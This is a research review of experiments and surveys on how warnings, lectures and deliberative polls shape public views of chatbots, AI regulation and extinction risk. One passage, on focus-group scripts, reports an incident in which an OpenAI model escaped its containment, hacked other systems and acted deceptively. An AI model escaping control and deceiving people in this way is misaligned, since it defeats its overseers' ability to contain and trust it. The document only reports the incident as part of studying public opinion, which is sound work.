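In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about using chatbots for health information on 500 US participants. A comparison group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window, much as users of commercial chatbots do. The other 384 first read a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer.

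The four versions of the cards covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how models produce errors, for example by generating text from probabilities. Everyone then watched the same five scripted conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, while explaining how the errors arise made no clear difference. People became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions, but not for company when they were lonely. This is modest evidence that they were distinguishing between uses rather than just turning against AI.

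The cards did not make people more confident overall in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, though Zhou and colleagues had also expected this effect. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among people who had done well on two knowledge questions at the start, those who had read the cards were more confident.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people need some prior knowledge to turn a warning into a decision. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Many said they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some drew the wrong lesson, including one who took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

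The finding about knowledgeable participants is tentative because it rests on a two-question score and comes from a set of exploratory tests, most of which found nothing. A loss of confidence might be an improvement for the people who knew least, since in the comparison group they were the surest about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not measure whether anyone later used chatbots more wisely.

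A much shorter warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models make mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade, manipulate or present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 per cent, or about two points on a 100-point scale. It had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue did not make the warning measurably more effective.

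This has some bearing on democratic oversight because citizens may ask a chatbot whether governments should regulate AI, and the company that made it has an interest in the answer. A warning should make citizens harder to manipulate. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it would also make them resist good arguments, and a warning that weakened good and bad arguments equally would not improve their judgement. The experiment also does not show which part of the warning worked. People may have become wary because they read that the chatbot could be wrong, or because they read that someone might be using it to influence them.

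Trust is evidently a crude measure of what people learn from a warning. In the health experiment, participants trusted chatbots less but were no surer about when to use them. In the political experiment, participants became harder to persuade even though their general trust barely changed.

### Which failures people notice

Warnings about wrong answers cover the failures people already know best. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025 about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 ways generative AI can fail, and had eight experts check them. Each participant saw one scenario. Half of the versions described only the use, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. The others also described the failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe that contains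 nuts and giving no warning.

People who were shown only how the AI would be used had to say what might go wrong. Invented facts came up in 26.7 per cent of their answers, and poor or unsatisfactory output in 27.8 per cent. They rarely mentioned malicious use, developers' misuse of data, or companies not being open about what their models can and cannot do. The researchers conclude that people notice the failures they meet as users and tend to miss those that stem from design and release decisions.

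Oversight of frontier AI is largely about those decisions. A regulator has to consider what a company tested, what it disclosed and whether it should have released the model. Learning to check a chatbot's citations doesn't teach people about any of these. The survey may exaggerate the gap, because in most scenarios respondents had to imagine themselves as ordinary users, which could have kept them from thinking about malicious use.

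In a rough comparison of the two versions of each scenario, describing the mistake generally did not widen people's view of the risks. People tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure, and the setting affected their answers far more. They thought of bodily injury in the scenario with the allergic friend and of false beliefs when Waso forgot Kenya in a list of African countries for a trivia night, although the researchers class both cases as failures of common sense. Only about 20 people saw each version, so this comparison could have missed small differences.

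Participants also said who should deal with AI's potential harms. Governments and regulators came up in 48.9 per cent of answers, AI companies in 46.7 per cent, users in 11.6 per cent and the general public in 7.1 per cent. Few people mentioned researchers or outside auditors. Many participants therefore wanted governments to act, even though the AI failures they knew best were wrong or unsatisfactory answers. People can evidently support oversight without knowing much about frontier risk, though knowing more could affect what kind of oversight they want. However, the sample was unusual because 93 per cent used generative AI.

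Even people with technical training may not apply what they know about risks. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 people, mostly students in AI-related programmes at one US university. On a five-point scale, respondents' concern about privacy averaged 3.98 when they were asked about it by name, but their risk rating averaged 3.14 for a scenario in which a smart-home assistant learns its user's habits. Computer science and data science students were more concerned about named risks than students in other fields, but they did not rate the scenarios as riskier, and they were more willing to adopt the technology.

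Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation", but the lower ratings could be reasonable, since one product may be less dangerous than the category it belongs to. People who choose to study AI probably liked it beforehand, which may explain why their willingness goes against the pattern Tully and colleagues found.

### From a wrong answer to frontier risk

Voters who know how far to trust a chatbot's answers must still decide whether its errors mean that AI is too weak to be dangerous or that its developers do not control it well. Explaining how chatbots work may encourage the more reassuring conclusion. People are often taught that a language model only predicts the next "token", which is a word or part of a word. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), a philosophy paper, points out that if present and future systems did nothing more, it would be hard to see how they could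 threaten humanity's existence. The paper objects to the word "just". Developers train a model to predict tokens, but that alone does not settle what the trained model can do. A student who remembers the lesson but not the objection may draw a false conclusion about danger from a true fact about training.

Correlations cannot show which inference people make. *Understanding support for AI regulation* estimates from German data that people who strongly agreed that AI spreads false information had a 55.8 per cent chance of fearing that it may become uncontrollable. They may have inferred the risk of losing control from the false information, or they may have given both answers because they were anxious about technology in general.

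Only an experiment could show how teaching people about AI's current limits affects their views of catastrophic risk or of rules for frontier developers, and no such experiment appears to have been published. Some experiments have taught people about these limits, and others have measured these views.

Some experiments teach people about AI but measure other things. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), short interactive lessons raised scores on three of four AI topics, so people can learn at least some AI literacy quickly. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a model in training. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated its own. Trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both lessons discussed AI's limits, so comparing the groups cannot isolate the effect of learning about those limits. *Presenting Large Language Models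 as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) included an explanation of next-word prediction, but measured people's beliefs about models' mental capacities, their trust and their general attitudes.

Other experiments measure views of regulation or catastrophe but tell participants about something other than AI's mistakes. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 people in the US messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its use. Short texts can therefore change views on AI policy, but these ones described a benefit. The Zurich experiments in the next section used texts about present harms, and the Harvard lecture that Kestin and Soares studied was about extinction.

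Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, come closest. They gave US participants seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Some versions used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and others described the same systems as mechanisms. The questions covered whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI, and how far safety testing can prevent harm. The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

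In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, using human-like wording in an explanation of AI made no substantial difference to people's views in the short run. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers, and their views of AI changed substantially, so a single reading session can affect opinions, at least when the text is alarming. But every group read a text, and none read a lesson on AI's limits. The questions on loss of control also differed before and after the reading, so the different questions could explain a change in the average score. The experiment therefore does not show whether the explanation itself makes people more or less worried about losing control of AI.

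For a direct test, researchers could randomly assign 3,000 people to three equal groups. One would learn what current models get wrong, another would learn this and also how quickly earlier limits disappeared, and the control group would read about something unrelated. All three would then estimate how often today's models make errors, predict what models will be able to do in a year, give a probability of catastrophe, and say whether companies should have to pass outside tests before releasing a frontier model. The researchers could check the error estimates immediately and the capability predictions a year later.

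If the lesson on limits made people complacent, those who took it would predict slower progress than the control group and support compulsory testing less. If it corrected hype without making them complacent, they would judge today's errors more accurately than the control group and predict progress at least as well. Results from the group that also learned about the trend would show whether adding it to the lesson prevents complacency.

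If support for testing were near 50 per cent, such a study with 1,000 people in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point difference. It could easily miss a difference of two or three points, which might still matter in a close vote. The researchers would also need to repeat the questions some weeks later.

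## What happens when people hear that AI could cause extinction

A warning about extinction differs from a lesson on chatbot errors because it concerns systems that do not exist yet and already contains a conclusion. Critics often object that people who hear AI may end humanity could lose interest in its biased decisions and false information, which would suit companies that would rather talk about the future than answer for their current products.

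In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis", that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

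Participants in the main groups saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read only about threats to humanity's existence, a second only about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

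All participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that answers to this "capability" question might reflect both how probable an outcome is and how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all of these questions. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group.

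| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
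| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck.

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of existential harm, by 6 or 7 per cent of the five-point scale's range. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only figure in the table that suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The small rise in the third experiment deserves more weight, because that experiment was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction effect but not a big one.

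People who read the extinction headlines also tended to rate present harms higher. On the five-point scale, these ratings rose about half to two thirds as much as ratings of existential harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the results, concludes that warnings of extinction clearly increase concern about present harms. Only the first experiment supports this after the correction, so the conclusion is too strong. Even if it were right, the increase would not be entirely good, because a rise in every worry at once suggests a change of mood more than better judgement. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI.

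In every group of the third experiment, participants thought existential harm was less likely than present harms, but they rated its impact, if it happened, about the same. That is strange if they were thinking of the end of humanity. Either a ten-point scale is too limited to show how much worse extinction would be than misinformation, or many participants were picturing something milder.

### Do present harms crowd out extinction?

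The opposite effect matters more for anyone who teaches the public about AI's flaws. If texts about present harms made people less worried about extinction, that would be the closest thing yet to evidence that learning about today's flaws makes people complacent.

The Zurich experiments could show whether reading about AI's present harms changes concern about existential risks, since one group read only about those harms before rating the risks. Hoes and Gilardi plot that group's average ratings, but their article does not estimate how far the headlines moved them, and its conclusion covers only the effect of extinction warnings. A reader who commented on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* noticed this omission and pointed out that there is no strong reason to expect the effect to be the same in both directions. The data are public, so another researcher could estimate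 the missing effect.

Even a clear finding that stories about discrimination and misinformation leave fear of extinction unchanged would be only weak evidence on whether lessons about what AI cannot do make people complacent. Those stories show AI doing damage, whereas a lesson on invented citations shows it being incompetent. Someone who reads about convincing fake videos has no reason to conclude that AI is too weak to be dangerous.

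Some failures may even raise concern about later systems. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes scripts that the research firm Engagious tested on focus groups of US liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The scripts began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophe. The first version supported the claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

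For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

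Both this incident and a made-up court case are AI failures, but only the incident resembles the loss of control that worries people about frontier AI. A lesson on current flaws may affect someone's view of extinction risk differently depending mainly on which flaws it covers. But the evidence is thin, because Engagious had no control group and the second script differed in other ways too, including by admitting that the risks sound like science fiction.

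None of this shows how warnings of extinction affect what governments pay attention to and fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the Zurich findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has given up both versions of the distraction argument. He thinks that campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have benefited from each other's work since 2023. The post replies that campaigners on present harms have made the word "safety" toxic to the US administration, but neither it nor Narayanan offers a measurement.

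### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University heard the extinction argument discussed for an hour, which is much more exposure than five headlines provide. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction, talked with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

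Kestin and Soares report that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The two averages differ because of how the survey recorded answers. Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the analysis counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so with 89 people, an odd number, it has to be one of the seven midpoints. It therefore stays at 50 until enough people move to higher ranges, and then goes straight to 70 without passing through values such as 56.

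If five people answer 12.5, 30, 50, 70 and 87.5 per cent, the median and the mean are both 50. If the middle person moves up one range, to 70, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by only four, although the other four have not changed their minds. The mean is therefore a better summary of the Harvard audience. It is still rough, because someone who went from 59 to 61 per cent counts as having moved by 20 points, while someone who went from 41 to 59 counts as not having moved.

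The change was concentrated among people who said they had heard little about the subject before.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

This is what one would expect if the arguments themselves caused the change, since only the newcomers had not already heard them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, but acknowledge that two people lowering their estimates is hardly evidence of that.

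However, the organisers asked the familiarity question only after the event. Listeners who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, and those who had heard nothing new may have overestimated it. Either tendency would produce some of the pattern in the table even if earlier knowledge made no difference.

The groups also began with similar estimates, but after the lecture, people with less earlier exposure to the arguments tended to give higher estimates than people with more. If longer familiarity with the subject makes estimates more accurate, some newcomers' estimates were too high.

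If warnings mostly move people who are new to them, their effect should shrink as they spread. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes four surveys that each asked 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 24 per cent in the latest survey. Otto calls the measure rough, but the rise is clear enough that a 2024 experiment may overstate the effect the same headlines would have now.

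### How much weight the lecture can bear

The audience did not represent the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In earlier polls that used the same wording, 70 per cent of US voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may well include those who left unimpressed.

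Something about the event almost certainly caused the rise, since outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in an hour. Without a comparison group that heard a different talk, nobody can tell whether the cause was the speaker's reasoning, the speaker's fluency, the mood of the room or a sense of which answer the organisers wanted. Answering anonymously reduces the last of these effects but does not remove it.

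Soares gave the talk, which promoted a book he co-wrote, and he co-wrote the paper about the talk's effects with the man who had interviewed him on stage. Nothing suggests they miscounted, and they are frank about most of the study's weaknesses. But their summary leads with the median and leaves out the mean. They also report that the changes are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis than if people were equally likely to move up or down. They chose that hypothesis to match the results, so the ratio could not have favoured "no effect". The rise is real, with 29 people moving up and six down, but it is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

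### Experts who barely moved

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether short readings changed the views of people who know AI well. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The 111 participants were mostly academic researchers, with some engineers and safety researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four passages.

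Field assigned the passages at random. One, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI systems will not share human aims. The second was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth served as a baseline. It was an ordinary magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, and it mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

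Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. Some comments fit that explanation. One participant objected that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and another saw no evidence, only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

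The survey was too small to support much of this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. The Zurich headlines shifted answers by around a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and a change of that size would usually go undetected in groups of 22. Field's experts may have shifted as much as the public did without his being able to detect it.

People who knew about safety research tended to be more concerned about AI. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. "Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final aim. People who knew this term were also less likely to think that catastrophic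 risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.23).

Field infers that some experts are sceptical because they have not read the research. This applies the deficit model to specialists, but the data fit at least as well with the explanation that people who already fear advanced AI go into safety research and learn its vocabulary there. Safety researchers were 9 per cent of the sample, and only 23 per cent of participants knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, so safety researchers may have been a large part of the well-informed group. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and nobody tested it.

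A low response rate adds to the doubt. About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety had more reason to reply. In his sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned about such risks.

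### Persuasion or understanding

A person can raise her estimate of the risk because she followed an argument and found it sound, or because a confident speaker made the danger feel real. The two look identical in a before-and-after survey. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines can hardly have conveyed much understanding, since five headlines with opening lines have little room to explain why an AI system might escape human control. They could show readers that serious newspapers take the idea seriously, which is a reason to trust the claim but doesn't explain it.

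Kestin and Soares think the rise in confidence at Harvard is evidence of genuine learning. People who changed their estimates also tended to feel surer of them. But successful persuasion also makes people more confident. After one evening, confidence rose most among people who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Specialists disagree almost completely on the question, and Field cites one researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent and another who puts it near zero. A newcomer who understood this disagreement might reasonably have become less confident.

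Asking people whether their views have changed is even less reliable, because people who have just read something alarming know which answer is expected. The post *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, where people answered the same question twice, a third gave a higher estimate after an hour. The two audiences differed, but it seems unlikely that three minutes of reading changed the views of more than twice as large a share of people.

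One way to test whether a listener has understood the argument is to ask how likely she thinks each step is. She might say there is an 80 per cent chance that companies will build AI far more capable than people, a 50 per cent chance that such AI would then pursue aims its makers did not intend, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody could then stop it. Together these give a risk of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. If she also puts the overall risk at 70 per cent, she may have other routes to disaster in mind, such as people using AI to build weapons. If she can't name any, she probably took the 70 per cent from the speaker. A listener who has understood should also be able to say what evidence would lower her estimate, and to state the best objection in terms a sceptic would accept.

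Researchers could also vary the quality of the argument by writing two talks with the same conclusion, length and tone, one with sound reasoning and one with a crucial step missing. Listeners who follow the reasoning should respond more to the sound talk. If both talks raise estimates equally, the reasoning did not matter. The researchers would need to agree in advance on what counts as a missing step, ideally with a sceptic on the team.

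Varying the order of opposing talks can also show how much people's estimates depend on who spoke last. Suppose newcomers start with an estimate of 30 per cent. Half hear the case for serious risk and then the case against, and the other half hear them in reverse order. If the first group ends at 20 per cent and the second at 45, the last speaker has largely decided the result. If both groups end near the same figure and can explain both cases, their estimates have a firmer basis, whether that figure is 15 per cent or 60.

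Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on extinction risk. Field came closest by comparing different arguments with a neutral article, but he asked only whether readers found the passages convincing and did not test whether they understood them.

Who delivers a warning may matter more as opinion divides along political lines. Liberals in the Engagious groups found the executives' warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a political gap in worry among the wider public that did not exist in 2023. If that gap keeps growing, changes in people's estimates of the risk will increasingly reflect whom they trust.

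### Believing it and acting on it

Campaigners care less about whether people understand AI than about whether a message gets them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI that would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, and they accept that AI could cause extinction.

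A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. People therefore could not rate every message highly, as they often do when they score messages one at a time. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk had the lowest average score, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

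Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. The test did not examine any of these, and the first fits badly with the Zurich and Harvard results. If people were avoiding reminders of death, they should have dismissed the extinction warnings, but participants raised their estimates on average.

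The ranking also shows only how messages compare with one another, so existential risk could come last and still move many people. Jobs could likewise come first without moving many. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what anyone might say about it, and a single odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

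A message can persuade voters without being true. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accuses the pollster Blue Rose Research of measuring how well a false claim about AI and jobs moves voters toward Democratic candidates. Whether or not that is fair to Blue Rose, such a test would reward a false message that worked, so it cannot show that the public has understood anything.

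Still, other polling supports the main finding that people can accept the risk of extinction and do little about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from around the start of June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI. Perhaps they think that nothing can be done, that extinction is far off, or did not mean their first answer very seriously. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that people who rejected making extinction risk from AI a global priority in an earlier survey most often said that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more.

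This gap may matter less for democratic oversight than it seems to. Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. Focus groups cannot show how common such views are, but they suggest that people can support controls on frontier AI without accepting that it might kill them.

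Trippenbach and colleagues hope that a campaign about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to compulsory safety testing, outside audits and legal liability, all of which a regulator could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that the same campaign could end with an age limit on chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control.

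## Deliberative Polls on AI in public decisions: Norway and Colorado

A Deliberative Poll gives people several hours with briefing materials, experts and one another. Two such polls have dealt with AI that helps officials or companies make decisions about individuals. One took place in Norway in 2022, and the other in the United States in October 2025, with a separate sample from Colorado, where legislators wanted to rewrite the state's AI law. Neither was about frontier AI, but the Norwegian poll measured how a day of learning about AI changed opinions, and the Colorado poll came early enough to have influenced a law.

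### Three decisions in Norway

In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked Norwegians about AI in three kinds of decision that officials made themselves. Arnesen describes them in *Enhancing public sector AI*. Staff at NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and a model that predicts how long someone will be off sick could help them. Case managers at another agency decide which municipality a refugee will settle in, and AI might find better matches. Parole also depends on case managers' assessments. Norway had not adopted AI for parole, but other countries use models that predict reoffending, and these are controversial.

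The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the national population register and recruited 207 of them. At events in June and September 2022, 118 people discussed AI in the public sector, while a control group of 89 discussed carbon capture and storage. Both groups received briefing materials on their subject and met for five hours on an online platform with an automated moderator. Each discussion group voted on which questions to send to the experts.

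In surveys before and after the event, people rated their support for the authorities "opening up" each decision to AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. The averages come from the article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

| Decision | AI group before | AI group after | Change in AI group | Change in control group | Difference in differences |
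|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.3 | 5.2 | +0.86 | +0.06 | 0.80 |
| Placing refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | +0.95 | +0.07 | 0.88 |
| Granting parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | +0.90 | −0.07 | 0.97 |

Support rose by nearly a full point for every use. On average, participants initially opposed only the use in parole decisions, and they ended up slightly in favour of it. The researchers' regression, which leaves out some incomplete answers, gives slightly larger effects of 0.85 to 1.00. (Its labels for refugees and parole appear to be swapped, because each column's starting average matches the other use.) The poll shows that support rose, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether it rose more for one use than for another. For sick leave, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 points.

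The sample resembled the population in age, sex and income, though it included few people over 70, but it was much better educated. About 61 per cent of participants had higher education, compared with 36 per cent of the people who were invited but did not take part. The researchers reweighted the results by age, sex and county and found almost no change, but these weights did not correct for education. If graduates warm to AI more readily than other people, the poll overstates how much opinion in the whole country would have shifted.

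### What made people more supportive

Participants felt they had learned something. On a five-point scale, their rating of their own knowledge of AI rose by 0.38 points more than the control group's. But their average rating afterwards was only between "little" and "somewhat good" knowledge, and none of them claimed "very good" knowledge.

Arnesen and colleagues present the poll as experimental support for earlier surveys that found a link between knowledge and support for AI. The experiment shows that the event raised both, but not that one caused the other. Participants rated their own knowledge and took no test of what they had learned, and self-ratings are a weak guide to measured knowledge. People who have spent five hours on a subject will probably say they know more about it, whether or not they could answer a question correctly.

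How knowledge is measured may matter a great deal, because enthusiasm for AI tended to rise with self-rated knowledge in Sweden but to fall with test scores in Tully and colleagues' American studies. Norway's later surveys fit the Swedish pattern. According to fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, an overview of the project behind the poll, public administrators reported knowing the most about AI and were the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees, while citizens reported knowing the least and were the most sceptical. But administrators may also like AI because it would save them work and they would not be subject to its decisions.

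Members of the control group also read a briefing, talked to strangers and heard from experts, but their views of AI did not change. So a pleasant day of being consulted, or news about AI that reached both groups, cannot alone explain the increase. Something in the material on AI, the conversations about it or the experts' answers must have caused most of it, though the poll's results do not show which.

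Deliberation does not make people favour every new technology. Randomly selected Norwegians discussed five ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air in a deliberative poll (Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues, 2026, *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies*). Compared with a control group, they rated one method 0.29 points higher on a four-point scale, and their ratings of the other four did not change significantly. Answers of "do not know" or "no opinion" fell by 71 per cent. Participants became more willing to give an opinion but not much more favourable, which makes the uniform rise in support for AI more striking.

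One possible reason is that the AI group also learned how the decisions are made. Relative to the control group, self-rated knowledge of how officials place refugees rose by 0.52 points, and of how NAV chooses people for meetings by 0.48. Both gains were larger than the gain in self-rated knowledge of AI. Participants may have vaguely pictured a computer deciding a refugee's future, then learned that a case manager already makes the choice by hand from information in a file. A prediction that helps the case manager would then seem a smaller step than they had feared. If so, the support came partly from learning about Norwegian bureaucracy and would be weak evidence of how people react to learning about AI.

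The choice of cases probably helped too. An unnecessary invitation to a meeting wastes an afternoon, and the refugees in the example already had permission to stay in Norway. But support for using AI in parole decisions, a much harder case, rose by about as much, so mild examples cannot be the whole explanation. Descriptions that state a drawback can reduce support. In an Australian survey, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, every specific use drew less support than AI in general. The most popular, at 42.3 per cent, was a system that gave people different care depending on whether they shared their health records. The Australian respondents did not deliberate, but the result suggests that a deliberative poll built on such examples would have started with less support and might have ended at a different level.

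Researchers could separate these causes by giving one group only the briefing, a second group the briefing and the discussion, and a third group the briefing, the discussion and the experts. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments of this kind on other subjects, by Farrar and colleagues in 2010 and Sandefur and colleagues in 2022. Norway's 118 participants would have been too few, since each group would have had only about 39 people. The second survey came at the end of the same day, so a follow-up some months later would also have been useful.

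The poll was a research project funded by the Research Council of Norway. Arnesen used it to argue that authorities should build deliberation into AI policy. Speakers from NAV and the tax administration presented their agencies' work on AI at the project's closing conference in June 2025, so officials had a chance to hear the findings. This does not show that the poll changed a decision.

### A national sample considers Colorado's law

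The American poll was more closely connected to legislation. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from the Colorado AI Act, which the state passed in 2024. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use AI. The poll covered predictive systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not generative AI.

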